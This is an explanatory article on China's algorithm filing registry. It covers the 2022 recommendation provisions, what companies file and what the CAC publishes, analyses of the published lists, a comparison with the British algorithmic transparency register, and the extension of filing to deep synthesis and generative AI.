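# China's algorithm filing registry

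## The filing duty in the 2022 recommendation rules

China's algorithm registry is an online system where companies file information about their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, which publishes lists from those records. The duty to file comes from the rules on algorithmic recommendation in internet information services (the recommendation provisions), in force since 1 March 2022. The duty applies to online services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. Later rules extended it to generative AI and to deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. On 9 November 2026 the CAC closed the original filing system and opened a single one for recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI and blockchain services, a change it announced in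 *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026).

### The regulator and the practice of filing

The CAC has one name as the office of a Communist Party commission on cybersecurity and another as a state agency. In *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018), DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy, calls the CAC the primary regulator of online content and dates its prominence to a 2013 crackdown on social media. The algorithm rules also began with control of content. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) follows them back to the Party's worry about Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm chose the stories readers saw. The recommendation provisions do not contain the words "artificial intelligence".

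Filing (备案, bei'an) means placing required information on record with an authority, which then issues a number. Chinese officials were using it long before they regulated algorithms. Under the State Council's *互联网信息服务管理办法* (2000), the basic rules for internet information services, providers that charge for information need a licence, while those that give it away need only file. Although a filing is legally distinct from a licence, the same article bars providers with neither from operating, so a filing could already be a condition of operating. The Ministry of Information Industry's *非经营性互联网信息服务备案管理办法* (2005) repeated the ban for free services.

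The recommendation provisions require providers to file and set penalties for those who do not, but no article makes filing a condition of operating. Legal scholars disagree over whether algorithm filing is in effect a licence.

### Five kinds of algorithm

The provisions cover more than the word "recommendation" suggests. Article 2 names five kinds of algorithm. *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, a guide by Wang and Yang from the law firm Guantao, defines them roughly as follows.

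| Kind | What the algorithm does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation and synthesis | Creates or edits text, images, speech or video, alone or as an aid | A chatbot that drafts a letter |
| Personalized push | Uses data on a person's attributes or behaviour to decide what to send them | A short-video feed |
| Ranking and selection | Sets or adjusts the order of content | A list of trending topics |
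| Retrieval and filtering | Matches content to a query, or screens it against set conditions | A search box; a filter for abusive comments |
| Scheduling and decision-making | Matches supply with demand, plans routes, or supplies the basis for such decisions | Assigning a meal order to a courier |

Work-scheduling algorithms look out of place in rules about online content. Sheehan links the provisions on them to a 2020 magazine article about food-delivery workers whose routes and delivery times were set by an algorithm. The article caused a public outcry, and within a year regulators had written protections for such workers into the rules.

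Article 2 ends its list of five kinds with "and other such algorithmic technologies", which is looser than Liu's (2025) reading in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* that the filing duty is limited to those five. Liu more convincingly points out that the duty attaches to a service rather than a technology. If a firm writes ranking software and sells it to a platform, the platform files under these provisions because it provides the service, and the firm does not.

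### From the 2021 opinions to the portal

*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), a comparison of the Chinese and British registers, starts the history of algorithm filing with the *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (English version by DigiChina, 2021). Nine agencies, including the CAC and the Party's propaganda department, signed this policy document on 17 September 2021 and gave themselves about three years to build a system of algorithm governance. Item 9 calls for a filing system with a clear scope and for regular publication of its results. Item 11 calls for strict action against violations that officials discover through monitoring, assessment or filing. The opinions instruct lower offices and set no deadlines or penalties for companies.

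The CAC had drafted the duty before the nine agencies signed the opinions. It released the draft provisions for comment three weeks earlier, on 27 August (DigiChina, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*, 2021). Digital Policy Alert's *Consultation closed on the Internet Information Service Algorithms Recommendation Management Regulations* notes a registration requirement in that draft. Comments closed on 26 September, and Xinhua's *China to tighten regulation of algorithms related to internet information services* (2021) reported the opinions three days later. The opinions seem to have added the support of eight other agencies to a plan the CAC already had.

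Three of those agencies, which oversee industry and telecommunications, policing, and market regulation, then issued the final text with the CAC on 31 December 2021. The official version is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), and DigiChina has an English version, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). The filing portal opened on 1 March 2022, the day the provisions took effect. According to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022), companies could use the portal to submit filings and check their status, and ordinary users could look up filed information. The CAC published its first list that August.

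On 8 April 2022 the CAC announced a campaign on algorithms, due to last until early December, in a notice available in English as DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the 'Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms' Special Action* (2022). Filing is the third of the campaign's five tasks. Officials were to explain the scope and the forms to companies, urge them to take stock of their algorithms as soon as possible, and make sure they filed promptly. The campaign also included on-site inspections, with priority given to large platforms that could sway public opinion. The notice is good evidence that the CAC was pressing companies to file, but it sets no target for the number of filings and doesn't show how companies responded.

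### What the provisions require

**Filing.** Under Article 24, a provider of a recommendation service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" must file through the portal within ten working days of starting the service. The article lists six items:

- the provider's name
- the form of the service
- its field of application
- the type of algorithm
- a self-assessment report on the algorithm
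- the content that the provider proposes to make public

The list ends with "other such information", which leaves the CAC room to ask for more.

The ten days run from the start of the service, so a company can lawfully launch first and file afterwards. Article 24 therefore does not require approval before launch for recommendation services, although Pi and colleagues call the Chinese system "pre-market approval" and practice may differ from the rule.

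The national or provincial office has thirty working days to respond (Article 25). If the materials are complete, it must accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry within that period. If they are incomplete, it must refuse and give its reason within the same period. The article gives no other ground for refusal. Since the provider has ten working days to file, a service could run for forty working days, or about eight weeks, without a number and without either side breaking the rules. In practice the wait was often longer. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, 2023), a note from the law firm Han Kun, puts it at two to three months, because officials often asked companies for corrections.

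After filing, the provider must show its filing number in a prominent place on its website or app, with a link to the published entry (Article 26). It has ten working days to update the filing if any filed information changes, and twenty working days to cancel the filing if the service closes.

Article 27 requires the same providers to carry out a security assessment "according to relevant State regulations", which is separate from the self-assessment report in the filing. The article does not name those regulations, but the most likely candidate is a set of rules that the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued in November 2018. Under those rules, a new service such as a microblog must submit its assessment report before it goes online, whereas the algorithm filing is due just after launch. The report covers the service as a whole, including checks on users' real identities, the keeping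 of logs and arrangements for helping the police. It goes to the local internet office and the police through a different platform from the filing. Xie and Zhao suspect that "relevant State regulations" may reach beyond the 2018 rules, since the telecommunications regulator runs its own security assessments.

Under Article 31, a provider that fails to file or to display its filing number first receives a warning or public criticism and an order to correct the problem, unless a higher law already sets a penalty. Officials suspend the provider's information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan only if it refuses to comply or the case is serious. The fine would be negligible for a large platform, but a suspension of new content would be damaging. Under Article 33, a provider that obtains its filing by hiding facts or submitting false materials loses the filing and receives a warning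 or public criticism, with the same suspension and fine in serious cases. The provisions set no fine of their own for skipping the Article 27 assessment and refer officials to other laws and rules.

### Which services must file

The filing duty depends on whether a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", a phrase the provisions do not define. The wording dates back at least to 2017, when the Cyberspace Administration of China's rules for online news providers, *互联网新闻信息服务新技术新应用安全评估管理规定*, used the terms "news public opinion attributes" and "social mobilization capability". The 2018 security assessment rules dropped the word "news" and applied the phrase to internet services in general. The China Media Project described the services targeted by the 2018 rules as those that could affect the news cycle, set the public agenda or support collective action.

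Article 2 of the 2018 rules comes closest to a definition. Its first part lists forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, public accounts, short video, live streaming, information sharing, mini-apps and similar services, as well as any service that adds such a function. Its second part covers any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can move people to take part in particular activities.

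A microblog with a list of trending topics clearly must file, because it ranks content and shows the result to users, and the 2018 list names microblogs. The provisions also mention hot-search lists specifically in two places, once as a place to present "mainstream" values and once as something providers may not manipulate.

A supermarket chain's program for deciding how much milk to reorder clearly does not have to be filed. Although it might count as "scheduling and decision-making", Article 2 of the provisions covers only algorithms that provide information to users of an internet information service, and this one provides it to a warehouse. The public-opinion test therefore does not arise, and the program would not meet it anyway.

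The text gives little help between these two. It has no size threshold, so a hobby forum with fifty members fits the words of the 2018 list. Article 23 lists user numbers as one factor in how closely officials should supervise a provider, but Article 24 exempts nobody for being small. Lawyers advise reading the test broadly. Xie and Zhao would apply it to any service that is fairly open to unspecified users or lets them comment and post, and Wang and Yang to practically any information service for the public. Both firms advise companies on compliance and lose nothing by being cautious, but Pi and colleagues also find that in practice the duty reaches all public-facing AI services. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a city government guide for companies, goes further by omitting the test from its statement of who must file an algorithm. A drafting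 comment still attached to the file quotes Article 24, where the test appears.

The courier app is the hardest case. Assigning a meal order gives nobody a channel for opinions, and sending a rider to a restaurant is not an obvious case of social mobilization. Yet Xie and Zhao report scheduling algorithms among the entries on the first four lists from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC may read "mobilization" widely enough to include directing a workforce. Or the app may qualify through another function, such as customer reviews, and its dispatch algorithm may then be covered too, because Article 24 applies the test to the service and its provider, not to each algorithm. Some companies may also have filed as a precaution. The CAC could settle the matter with a definition, but its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November 2026, applies the same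 phrase to generative AI services without explaining it.

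## What the published lists show

On 12 August 2022, five months after the filing portal opened, the CAC published its first list of accepted filings, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022). It covers 30 algorithms filed by 24 legal entities, including Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and Meituan. At least five of the 24 belonged to Alibaba: the shopping sites Taobao and Tmall, the workplace app DingTalk, the logistics company Cainiao and the video site Youku.

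### The first 30 entries

The list is a table with one row for each algorithm. Its columns are the serial number, the algorithm's name, its category, the entity that filed it, the products that use it, its main use, the filing number and remarks. The remarks column is blank throughout. Only the "main use" column describes how an algorithm works, in a sentence or two supplied by the company.

| Category | Filings | Examples |
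|---|---|---|
| Personalized push | 17 | Douyin's feed; job suggestions on the recruitment app Zhaopin |
| Ranking and selection | 4 | Weibo's trending topics; Tmall's product rankings |
| Retrieval and filtering | 4 | 360's search engine; Baidu's screening of user posts |
| Scheduling and decision-making | 3 | Meituan's assignment of riders; Cainiao's predicted parcel times |
| Generation and synthesis | 2 | Kuaishou's photo and video effects; DingTalk's speech-to-text |

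ByteDance made a single filing for Douyin (the Chinese counterpart of TikTok), Xigua Video and the news app Toutiao. The company writes that the algorithm recommends articles, videos, goods and services based on what users have clicked, how long they watched, and what they liked, commented on, shared or marked as uninteresting. Users of such apps could have guessed most of this. ByteDance doesn't say how much a minute of viewing counts relative to a like, which would be far more interesting. The other companies wrote similar descriptions, and 16 of the 17 personalized-push entries contain the same stock phrase, that the algorithm recommends things the user "may be interested in".

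Meituan's entry covers the kind of algorithm behind the 2020 outcry over delivery work. The company writes that the algorithm both calculates when an order should arrive and matches the order to a rider. Meituan does not say how many minutes a rider gets or what happens when the estimate is wrong.

Baidu's content-safety algorithm checks what users post on Baidu's forums, encyclopedia and other services for illegal content and deals with what it finds. The entry doesn't include a definition of illegal content or the algorithm's error rate.

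The oddest entry is for Tencent News. Tencent writes that the algorithm selects high-quality stories for the top-news section and orders them by "intervention strategies". The other three ranking entries refer to data on users' behaviour, and Tmall calls its product ranking "objective". Tencent is the only company on the list to mention intervention. It does not explain who intervenes or why, but the phrase suggests that popularity alone does not decide the order.

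The list also covers more kinds of algorithms than the public-opinion test would suggest. Linklaters, a law firm, had expected mostly news and other content services, and was surprised to find algorithms for recommending jobs and products, arranging food deliveries and turning speech into text. It wondered whether companies were keen to look compliant or whether provincial offices were telling them to file. The firm was particularly unsure about Futu, a stock-trading app that filed the algorithm behind its financial news feed, since the rules did not clearly require it. The list does not give the reasons for filings.

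### The filing number

Each filing number has 21 digits, which follow a pattern. Baidu's search algorithm, for example, has the number 110108645502804220013. The interpretation below comes from comparing the 30 numbers, not from an official key.

| Digits | Probable meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 110108 | Haidian district, Beijing | Matches the standard Chinese code for the district |
| 64550280 | Baidu's legal entity | Identical in all three of Baidu's numbers |
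| 4 | Retrieval and filtering | This digit matches the category in all 30 entries |
| 22 | The year 2022 | Identical in all 30 entries |
| 001 | Baidu's first filing in this category | Its second has 002 |
| 3 | Perhaps a check digit | Follows no visible sequence |

If this is right, the numbers include locations, which the list has no column for. They place 18 of the 30 filings in Beijing, five in Hangzhou and four in Shenzhen. They may also indicate that some filings are missing from the list. The parenting app Qinbaobao has one entry, but its number marks it as the company's second in that category. The first may have failed, the company may have withdrawn it, or officials may still have been reviewing it in August 2022.

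### Press reception

Early reports overstated the list's importance. A Reuters story in The Star, *China regulator says Alibaba, Tencent have submitted app algorithm details*, described the technology giants as complying with a drive to tighten oversight, part of a wider crackdown on the sector. A Bloomberg report, published by Caixin as *China Peeks Behind the Curtain at Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent* (2022), called the move unprecedented and said it might compromise corporate secrets. But it also said that the public list contained no code and that outsiders did not know what companies had shown regulators in private.

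The technology blog Interconnected reposted the list. Its post *So Which Algorithms Do the Chinese Regulators Have* concluded that the CAC had gained access to the algorithms themselves and, because ByteDance shares technology across its apps, effectively had TikTok's as well. The published entry doesn't support that conclusion, since it amounts to one sentence about clicks and likes. The list doesn't show what companies hand over in private.

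Interconnected noted that the ride-hailing company Didi was missing from the list, although Meituan's similar dispatch algorithm was on it. The retailers JD.com and Pinduoduo and the video site Bilibili were missing too. The list included Kuaishou's algorithm for visual effects but not one from ByteDance, which offered similar effects in Douyin. Interconnected took that as a sign that the two companies had different attitudes to the regulator, but timing could explain it just as well. The list contains only filings that officials had accepted by August, and the CAC had said that it would add more. A missing company might have filed late, been waiting for an answer, or not filed at all.

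### The one-page filing and Weibo's formula

Besides the table, readers could open fuller filings from the registry's website. Sheehan and Du (2022) examined these in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*. Most were a single page with six short answers, under headings such as "Algorithm Fundamentals" and "Algorithm Operating Mechanism".

Their example is Weibo's list of trending topics. In the August table, Weibo had written only that it ranks topics by data on users' searches, discussion and sharing. In the longer filing it described a calculation:

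*score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient*

Weibo adds together a topic's scores for searches, discussion and dissemination, so a topic that many people search for can trend even if few discuss it. The sum is then multiplied by a coefficient, which can change the order of topics. In an invented example, one topic scores 60 for searches, 20 for discussion and 20 for dissemination, with a coefficient of 1, for a total of 100. A second topic scores only 30, 20 and 10 but has a coefficient of 2, so its total is 120 and it ranks higher, even though it doesn't beat the first topic on any of the three measures.

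However, nobody could use the formula to work out a real ranking. It does not show how Weibo turns searches or posts into popularity scores, whether a search counts for as much as a post, or the period over which Weibo counts them. It also does not show how Weibo calculates the coefficient, which could matter more than everything else combined. The lack of a term for staff decisions is another serious gap. A sum of popularity scores will not by itself favour the "mainstream" values that the provisions call for, so if Weibo complies, it must do so by means outside the formula.

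Sheehan and Du thought that someone with no knowledge of the algorithm could have roughly guessed the description. That seems fair except for the multiplication, which would be a little harder to guess. Liu argues on legal grounds that the registry lacks a proper mechanism for disclosing information and that the rules should include one.

### From 30 filings to 5,822

The published lists stayed short for the first year and then grew quickly. Digital Policy Alert records 39 algorithms in the April 2023 list. By August 2024 the CAC was publishing separate batches for deep synthesis, and one of them added 487 algorithms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*.

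Pi and colleagues analysed the entries published up to November 2025. The CAC released them as a series of Word documents, so anyone studying the whole set had to download and combine the files by hand. The researchers counted entries by date, category and filing entity, and found 5,822 unique entries from 3,787 entities, an average of about 1.5 each.

The largest change is the growth of generation and synthesis algorithms, from two of the 30 algorithms listed in August 2022 to about 87 per cent of the full dataset. That share consists of 67.3 per cent from companies that offer such services to users and another 20 per cent from companies that supply the technology to other businesses. The surge began in mid-2023. The registry was originally meant for recommendation, ranking, search, filtering and scheduling algorithms, which now make up roughly one entry in eight.

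Pi and colleagues describe this as the rapid commercialization of generative AI, and much of it surely is. But two things inflate the figure. First, their "generative AI" label covers the registry's whole category of generation and synthesis, under which DingTalk filed its speech-to-text feature in 2022. Second, firms that only supply recommendation software do not have to file, but the later rules on deep synthesis extend the filing procedures to firms that provide technical support. A synthesis algorithm can therefore produce two filings, one from the supplier and one from the service, while a ranking algorithm would produce one. The lists are good evidence that synthesis grew enormously after 2022, but the 87 per cent is not its share of the algorithms in use in China.

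The researchers also found that 76 per cent of entities had filed only one algorithm, and inferred that most participants were small. But 19 of the 24 entities on the first list, or 79 per cent, also had a single entry, among them the large companies ByteDance, Meituan and Xiaomi. Many of the thousands of companies that filed later are probably small, but the number of filings cannot establish that.

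At the other end of the scale, the five largest filers were:

- Tencent, with 33
- ByteDance, with 23
- Baidu, with 19
- SenseTime, a company known for image recognition, with 16
- Xiaobing, a chatbot company that began at Microsoft, with 14

Together they account for 105 entries, less than 2 per cent of the total. Alibaba's absence is surprising because the company had at least five of the first 30. The likely reason is that the lists record legal entities, and Alibaba files through several. A ranking by corporate group could look quite different.

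The number of filings is a poor measure of a company's importance. DeepSeek, the clearest example, had only two. The first appeared in the June 2024 batch, seven months before the company launched the model that made it famous, and nothing in the entry distinguished it from hundreds of others.

Pi and colleagues nevertheless argue that a register with poor individual records can help officials spot trends and give outside researchers a view of the market. A one-line description does not help someone audit an algorithm, but several thousand of them, each with a date, a category and a company, show when a technology spread, which firms adopted it and where they are. The argument holds for those purposes, because it depends on simple fields that a company has little reason to distort. The boom in synthesis filings, for example, would be hard to see from any single entry.

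The published lists do not show how widely people use an algorithm or how well it works. ByteDance's filing for three of the country's biggest apps counts as one entry, the same as a filing for an app with a few hundred users. The lists also cannot show how many companies obey the rules, because they omit refused applications and services that never filed. Since the CAC publishes new filings in batches, a running total may include services that have since closed.

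The count is now a year old. The Cyberspace Administration of China has published a newer total of 1,245 by the end of October 2026, but that total is for generative AI services, which the agency counts separately. In late 2025, Pi and colleagues found no web page where the public could search or filter the entries. IT Home reported that the system that replaced the old portal in November 2026 lets people search by company, filing name or filing number. This helps users check a particular app, but a researcher who wants to repeat the count would still need the complete lists.

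## What companies tell the regulator but not the public

The published entries are short extracts from much longer filings. A company completes several pages of an online form and uploads documents, including a security self-assessment, in which it describes the algorithm's risks and safeguards. The CAC does not publish the full forms or the self-assessments. Outsiders know roughly what companies must submit because in February 2022 the agency posted a user manual on the registry's website, with screenshots of many of the form's pages.

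Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, a newsletter post from August 2022, gave an early field-by-field account of the manual. Sheehan and Du studied the manual and its screenshots that December. Pi and colleagues later analysed the manual together with the CAC's self-assessment templates and other official guidance.

These documents are good evidence of what the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) asks for. They contain no company's answers, so they don't show how detailed the answers are or whether officials check them. The documents also describe the old system. The CAC's notice of 9 November 2026 did not describe the new forms, so some fields may have changed.

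### One filing in three parts

A company filing an algorithm, such as the one behind a short-video feed, first submits its business licence, its legal representative's identity document, the record or licence that websites and apps need in mainland China, and a signed letter of commitment. It must also name the person responsible for the algorithm and supply that person's identity document and proof of employment. The proof of employment presumably stops companies from naming an outside consultant.

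Officials must approve these details before the company can file the algorithm, according to the Guangzhou guide. Xie and Zhao single out two documents in the filing as having real substance: the self-assessment and, from this first part, a statement of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security. Together, the two documents cover the company's internal organization, rules and safeguards.

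In the second part, the company enters the algorithm's type, name, version, launch date and field of application, then uploads the self-assessment and the text it proposes to make public. On a more detailed page, it describes the algorithm in at most 200 Chinese characters, about a paragraph, and picks from a menu the setting in which it uses the algorithm. It also answers yes or no to whether the input includes biometric data, such as faces or voices, and whether it includes identity information. Officials cannot tell from a "yes" which data the company uses or how long it keeps them.

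The same page has fields for the name and source of each dataset that the company used to train the algorithm, whether open-source or built in-house. Sheehan and Du treat this as a requirement and count it among the manual's most important revelations. However, Pekingnology reported that companies could leave the entire training-data section blank, a point Sheehan and Du do not address. An optional section would make some sense, since an algorithm that follows handwritten rules has no training data, but it would also let a company with plenty of training data withhold the details. The manual shows that the CAC wanted this information in 2022, but not how often companies provided it.

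The manual gives only the titles of two further sections, "algorithm strategy" and "algorithm risk and prevention mechanism". Pekingnology used Article 12 of the recommendation provisions to interpret "strategy". That article encourages companies to use tactics such as lowering the weight of some content and scattering similar items. ByteDance's longer public description of Douyin's algorithm also mentions "scattering" and "intervention" after the model has made its predictions. If the strategy section covers such adjustments, officials may receive the information missing from Weibo's public formula.

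The third part covers the product. The company describes each function that uses the algorithm and the path a user takes to reach it. It also reports the number of monthly active users, users' controls over personalization, and its measures to protect minors. An official can easily verify some of this by opening the app, following the path and checking for the switch that turns off personalized recommendations. The user numbers are a major omission from the published lists.

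### How the self-assessment varies

In 2022 Sheehan and Du could only guess what the self-assessment covered. They suggested control of public expression, misuse of generative models, and adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Pi and colleagues found seven self-assessment templates, which differ by type of algorithm, and compared the safeguards each one requires.

| Required safeguard | Personalized push | Generative AI service | Scheduling |
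|---|---|---|---|
| Risk mitigation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection of users' rights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Governance of content | Yes | Yes | No |
| Diversity of content | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluation of decisions | No | No | Yes |
| Security of the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Security of data | No | Yes | No |

The video company would have to explain how it keeps its feed varied. Its answer might resemble ByteDance's public description of Douyin, in which the company writes that part of each recommendation comes from categories the user has seldom watched and that it adds a random item each time. The chatbot company would not have to explain variety, but it would have to cover the security of its model and its data. For recommendation and ranking, Pi and colleagues describe the main concerns as bias, manipulation and users' autonomy. For generative AI, they describe them as national security,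 misinformation and harmful output.

The differences mostly follow how each kind of service works. For example, a firm that supplies generative AI only to other businesses does not have to cover content governance, presumably because its customers run the services that the public sees. Oddly, a company filing a personalized push algorithm does not have to cover data security, even though these algorithms depend on records of what people do. It does still have to answer the form's two questions about personal data.

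However, the comparison gives only the headings of the report, which the company writes about itself. The headings don't show whether the company supports its claims about diversity with a year of measurements or just a paragraph of assurances.

### The fear about source code

When the first list came out, many observers worried that companies had given the government their source code. The question came up throughout the press coverage, including in Bloomberg Law's *Tech Giants Share Details of Prized Algorithms With Beijing* (2022). Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the firm Trivium China, told McGregor (2022), in *China’s Big Tech built some of the world’s most powerful algorithms*, that the CAC's future access to code was "a big question mark".

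The manual makes the fear that companies must hand over their code look exaggerated. Neither account of the manual mentions a field for code, and a 200-character description cannot replace the code itself. Companies can upload files of up to 20 megabytes, which could hold a lot of code but not a large platform's trained model, and these uploads are for reports and the public text. Sheehan and Du concluded that the registry did not seem to give the government direct access to algorithms or their code, and added that further reporting supported this. Caixin had also reported in August that the CAC required only basic information "for now".

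The evidence suggests that companies do not routinely hand over code through the registry. Some doubt remains because two sections have no screenshots, although their titles suggest written explanations. Officials may also have seen code during on-site inspections in the 2022 campaign on algorithms, but a filing manual would not show what they examined there.

### Whether officials can use the filings

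Officials may find even the simpler material hard to assess. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance's staff resorted to metaphors and simple wording to explain their points to CAC officials. This is weak evidence about the agency as a whole, because it is a second-hand account of one meeting several years ago, and engineers often use metaphors with intelligent people.

Pi and colleagues consider the templates sophisticated but could not establish whether officials can verify the answers, because they worked from public documents and did not observe any reviews. Their account of the review is also inconsistent. The main text presents the Chinese system as one of regulatory verification, but an appendix describes the review of ordinary algorithm filings as a procedural check through the online system and reserves the term "substantive review" for large generative models.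 For ordinary filings, the appendix fits the law better, since under Article 25 officials can refuse a filing only if its materials are incomplete. It also fits Xie and Zhao's experience that officials often ask for corrections, which shows that officials read the filings but not how critically.

Better-trained officials would solve only part of the problem. A modern recommendation algorithm learns from enormous numbers of clicks and viewing times, and stores what it has learned as numerical weights. Its engineers can explain what data it uses and what they trained it to predict, but often not why it showed a particular video to a particular person. Sheehan and Du raise this "black box" problem and doubt that research on interpreting such models will soon be good enough for regulators. Source code would not have helped much either, because it contains the training procedure but not the weights.

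Sheehan and Du nevertheless see value in basic records. Before the registry, they argue, Chinese officials "didn't know what they didn't know". With a list of influential algorithms, a responsible person for each and perhaps some dataset names, an official can see what information is missing and whom to ask for it. Sheehan and Du compare this with China's early attempts to control the internet and social media, which outsiders often called futile. The government gradually learned how the industry worked and tightened its demands.

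Their prediction that the CAC would ask for more has held up well. Pi and colleagues report that requirements for labelling AI-generated content became part of the existing filing procedures in 2025, and generative AI services now need extra documents and tests. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the CAC has become better at assessing what companies submit. If it could not assess shorter filings, requiring longer ones will not necessarily help.

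### The British register and model cards

The British government publishes far more about its own algorithms. Public bodies use a common template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, to describe tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. The scheme was voluntary when it began in 2021 and became mandatory for central government in February 2024. By 2025 the register had about 80 records.

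| | Chinese registry before November 2026 | British register |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Mainly companies with public-facing services | Central government and some other public bodies |
| Training data | On the form, but secret | Public |
| Risks and safeguards | In the self-assessment, which is secret | Public |
| Updates | Within ten working days of a change | When the public body considers a change substantive |
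| Failure to file | Warnings, fines or suspension of updates | No formal penalty |

British records also cover human review, appeals and the model's performance, and anyone can search them. But no regulator reviews them, and a department can deploy a tool without registering it.

Public register entries can be incomplete or out of date. In 2022 Hampshire and Thames Valley Police registered DARAT, a system meant to help officers grade the risk of future domestic abuse. The record lists the data sources and 46 risk factors, far more than the public learns about any algorithm in the Chinese lists. It also includes a promise of an impact assessment before deployment. Pi and colleagues found that by 2025 the police had put the project on hold but had neither added the assessment nor updated the entry. The researchers learned about the hold from other sources. A House of Lords committee had written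 in 2022 that the register would need regular reviews and some form of penalty to stay reliable.

But publication let outsiders notice the missing assessment. If a Chinese company left a similar gap in its self-assessment, only officials could find it. The British register, however, covers the government's own tools, and a government has less reason to worry about competitors than ByteDance does. The British example therefore doesn't prove that China could publish every filing without harming companies.

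Model cards are a closer match in content. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto proposed these short documents, which describe a model's intended uses, limitations and performance. Many also cover its architecture and training data, as the Chinese filings do. Sheehan and Du point out that model cards usually focus on performance, often comparing results across demographic groups, while the Chinese registry focuses on security. Model cards are also meant for readers outside government, who can use them to look for bias.

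### Who decides what counts as a risk

The registry is a poor source of public information. The public gets a few general sentences that the company drafted, and the government withholds the rest. Trade secrecy is a fair reason to withhold some of it. If Weibo published its "interaction rate coefficient", competitors could copy it and marketing firms could try to exploit it. But secrecy is a poor reason to withhold an app's measures for protecting children. The new system's search function will help little if the entries stay the same.

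Pi and colleagues think it is a mistake to judge every register mainly by transparency. They conclude that the Chinese design puts regulatory oversight and administrative control first, and by that standard the secrecy is less of a defect. They also find an industrial purpose, as Shenzhen has offered subsidies of up to one million yuan for each registered algorithm. Sheehan and Du also see the registry as a tool of state supervision, but they emphasize its politics. The government defines security and risk, and does not invite citizens to evaluate bias. In their view, the registry reinforces the Communist Party's position as the final judge of such questions.

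The government's list of risks overlaps with what users might want. All seven templates require protection of users' rights, and Schaefer told McGregor that half of the regulations dealt with consumer rights and half with control of online content. The scheduling template, which covers algorithms that set delivery times, also requires an evaluation of the algorithm's decisions. But a courier who thinks those times are dangerous cannot read the evaluation or find out whether the company counted road accidents as a risk.

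The conflict is sharper for algorithms that filter content. Under that template, a company must explain how it governs content and protects users' rights. A filter that deletes a lawful complaint about a local official might do well on content governance but badly on users' rights. The person who wrote the complaint cannot see the self-assessment, and the CAC, which also polices online content, decides whether the filter works properly.

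## How filing was extended to deep synthesis and generative AI

The CAC extended the filing duty to deep synthesis in January 2023 and to generative AI that August. Both sets of rules refer companies back to the filing procedure in the recommendation provisions. Under the written rules, a company would therefore file a chatbot in the same way as a video feed. In practice, officials developed a second, much more demanding procedure for public generative AI services.

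### Two rules that borrow the filing duty

Sheehan traces the popularity of the term "deep synthesis" to a 2020 report in which Tencent's research institute proposed it as a neutral alternative to "deepfake" and described many harmless uses of the technology. Regulators adopted the term and defined it very broadly to include generated text and image enhancement as well as swapped faces. Sheehan thinks the report may have partly backfired by widening the rules. As a result of the broad definition, a regulation that began with fake videos covered chatbots before the CAC had written rules specifically for them.

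Article 19 of the deep synthesis rules, which Xie and Zhao quote, requires service providers that meet the public-opinion test to file under the recommendation provisions. "Technical supporters", the firms that supply the technology behind someone else's service, must file "with reference to" the same requirement. The test appears only in the sentence about providers, so it is unclear whether it also applies to a supplier with no public users. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a later overview from the same law firm, applies the test to both.

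Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model twice, once as a service provider for the app and website that the public uses, and once as a technical supporter for the products it sells to businesses. If a bank built a customer-service chatbot on ERNIE, the bank would be the chatbot's service provider and Baidu would be the technical supporter.

Article 15 of the rules also requires a security assessment for tools that generate or edit faces and voices, and for tools that depict objects or scenes that may affect national security, the national image or the public interest. The requirement applies to any supplier of these tools, and the supplier can do the assessment itself or hire a specialist.

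Article 17 of the generative AI measures adds even less. It requires providers that meet the public-opinion test to carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and to file under the recommendation provisions, but it sets no new deadline, form or test. Read literally, it lets a company launch a chatbot and file within ten working days of the launch.

The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, including foreign ones, but not to research or internal use. In August 2023 Xie and Zhao warned that it was unclear what counted as serving the public. A firm that sells only to businesses might count if its customers use the product to answer the public's questions. A trial version with enough users might count too, as might an app that passes questions to another company's model.

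### The second procedure

The most detailed account of what happened next is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through filing. They described a "dual registration system" in which a company usually completes an ordinary algorithm filing first. The lawyers regarded this first filing as largely a formality, and many products need no other. A public chatbot or image generator also needs a second filing, which the CAC calls generative AI service filing and lawyers often call large-model filing.

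The second filing has five main attachments:

- a security self-assessment
- the service agreement for the model
- the rules for the people who label its training data
- a list of keywords that the company blocks
- a set of questions for testing the model

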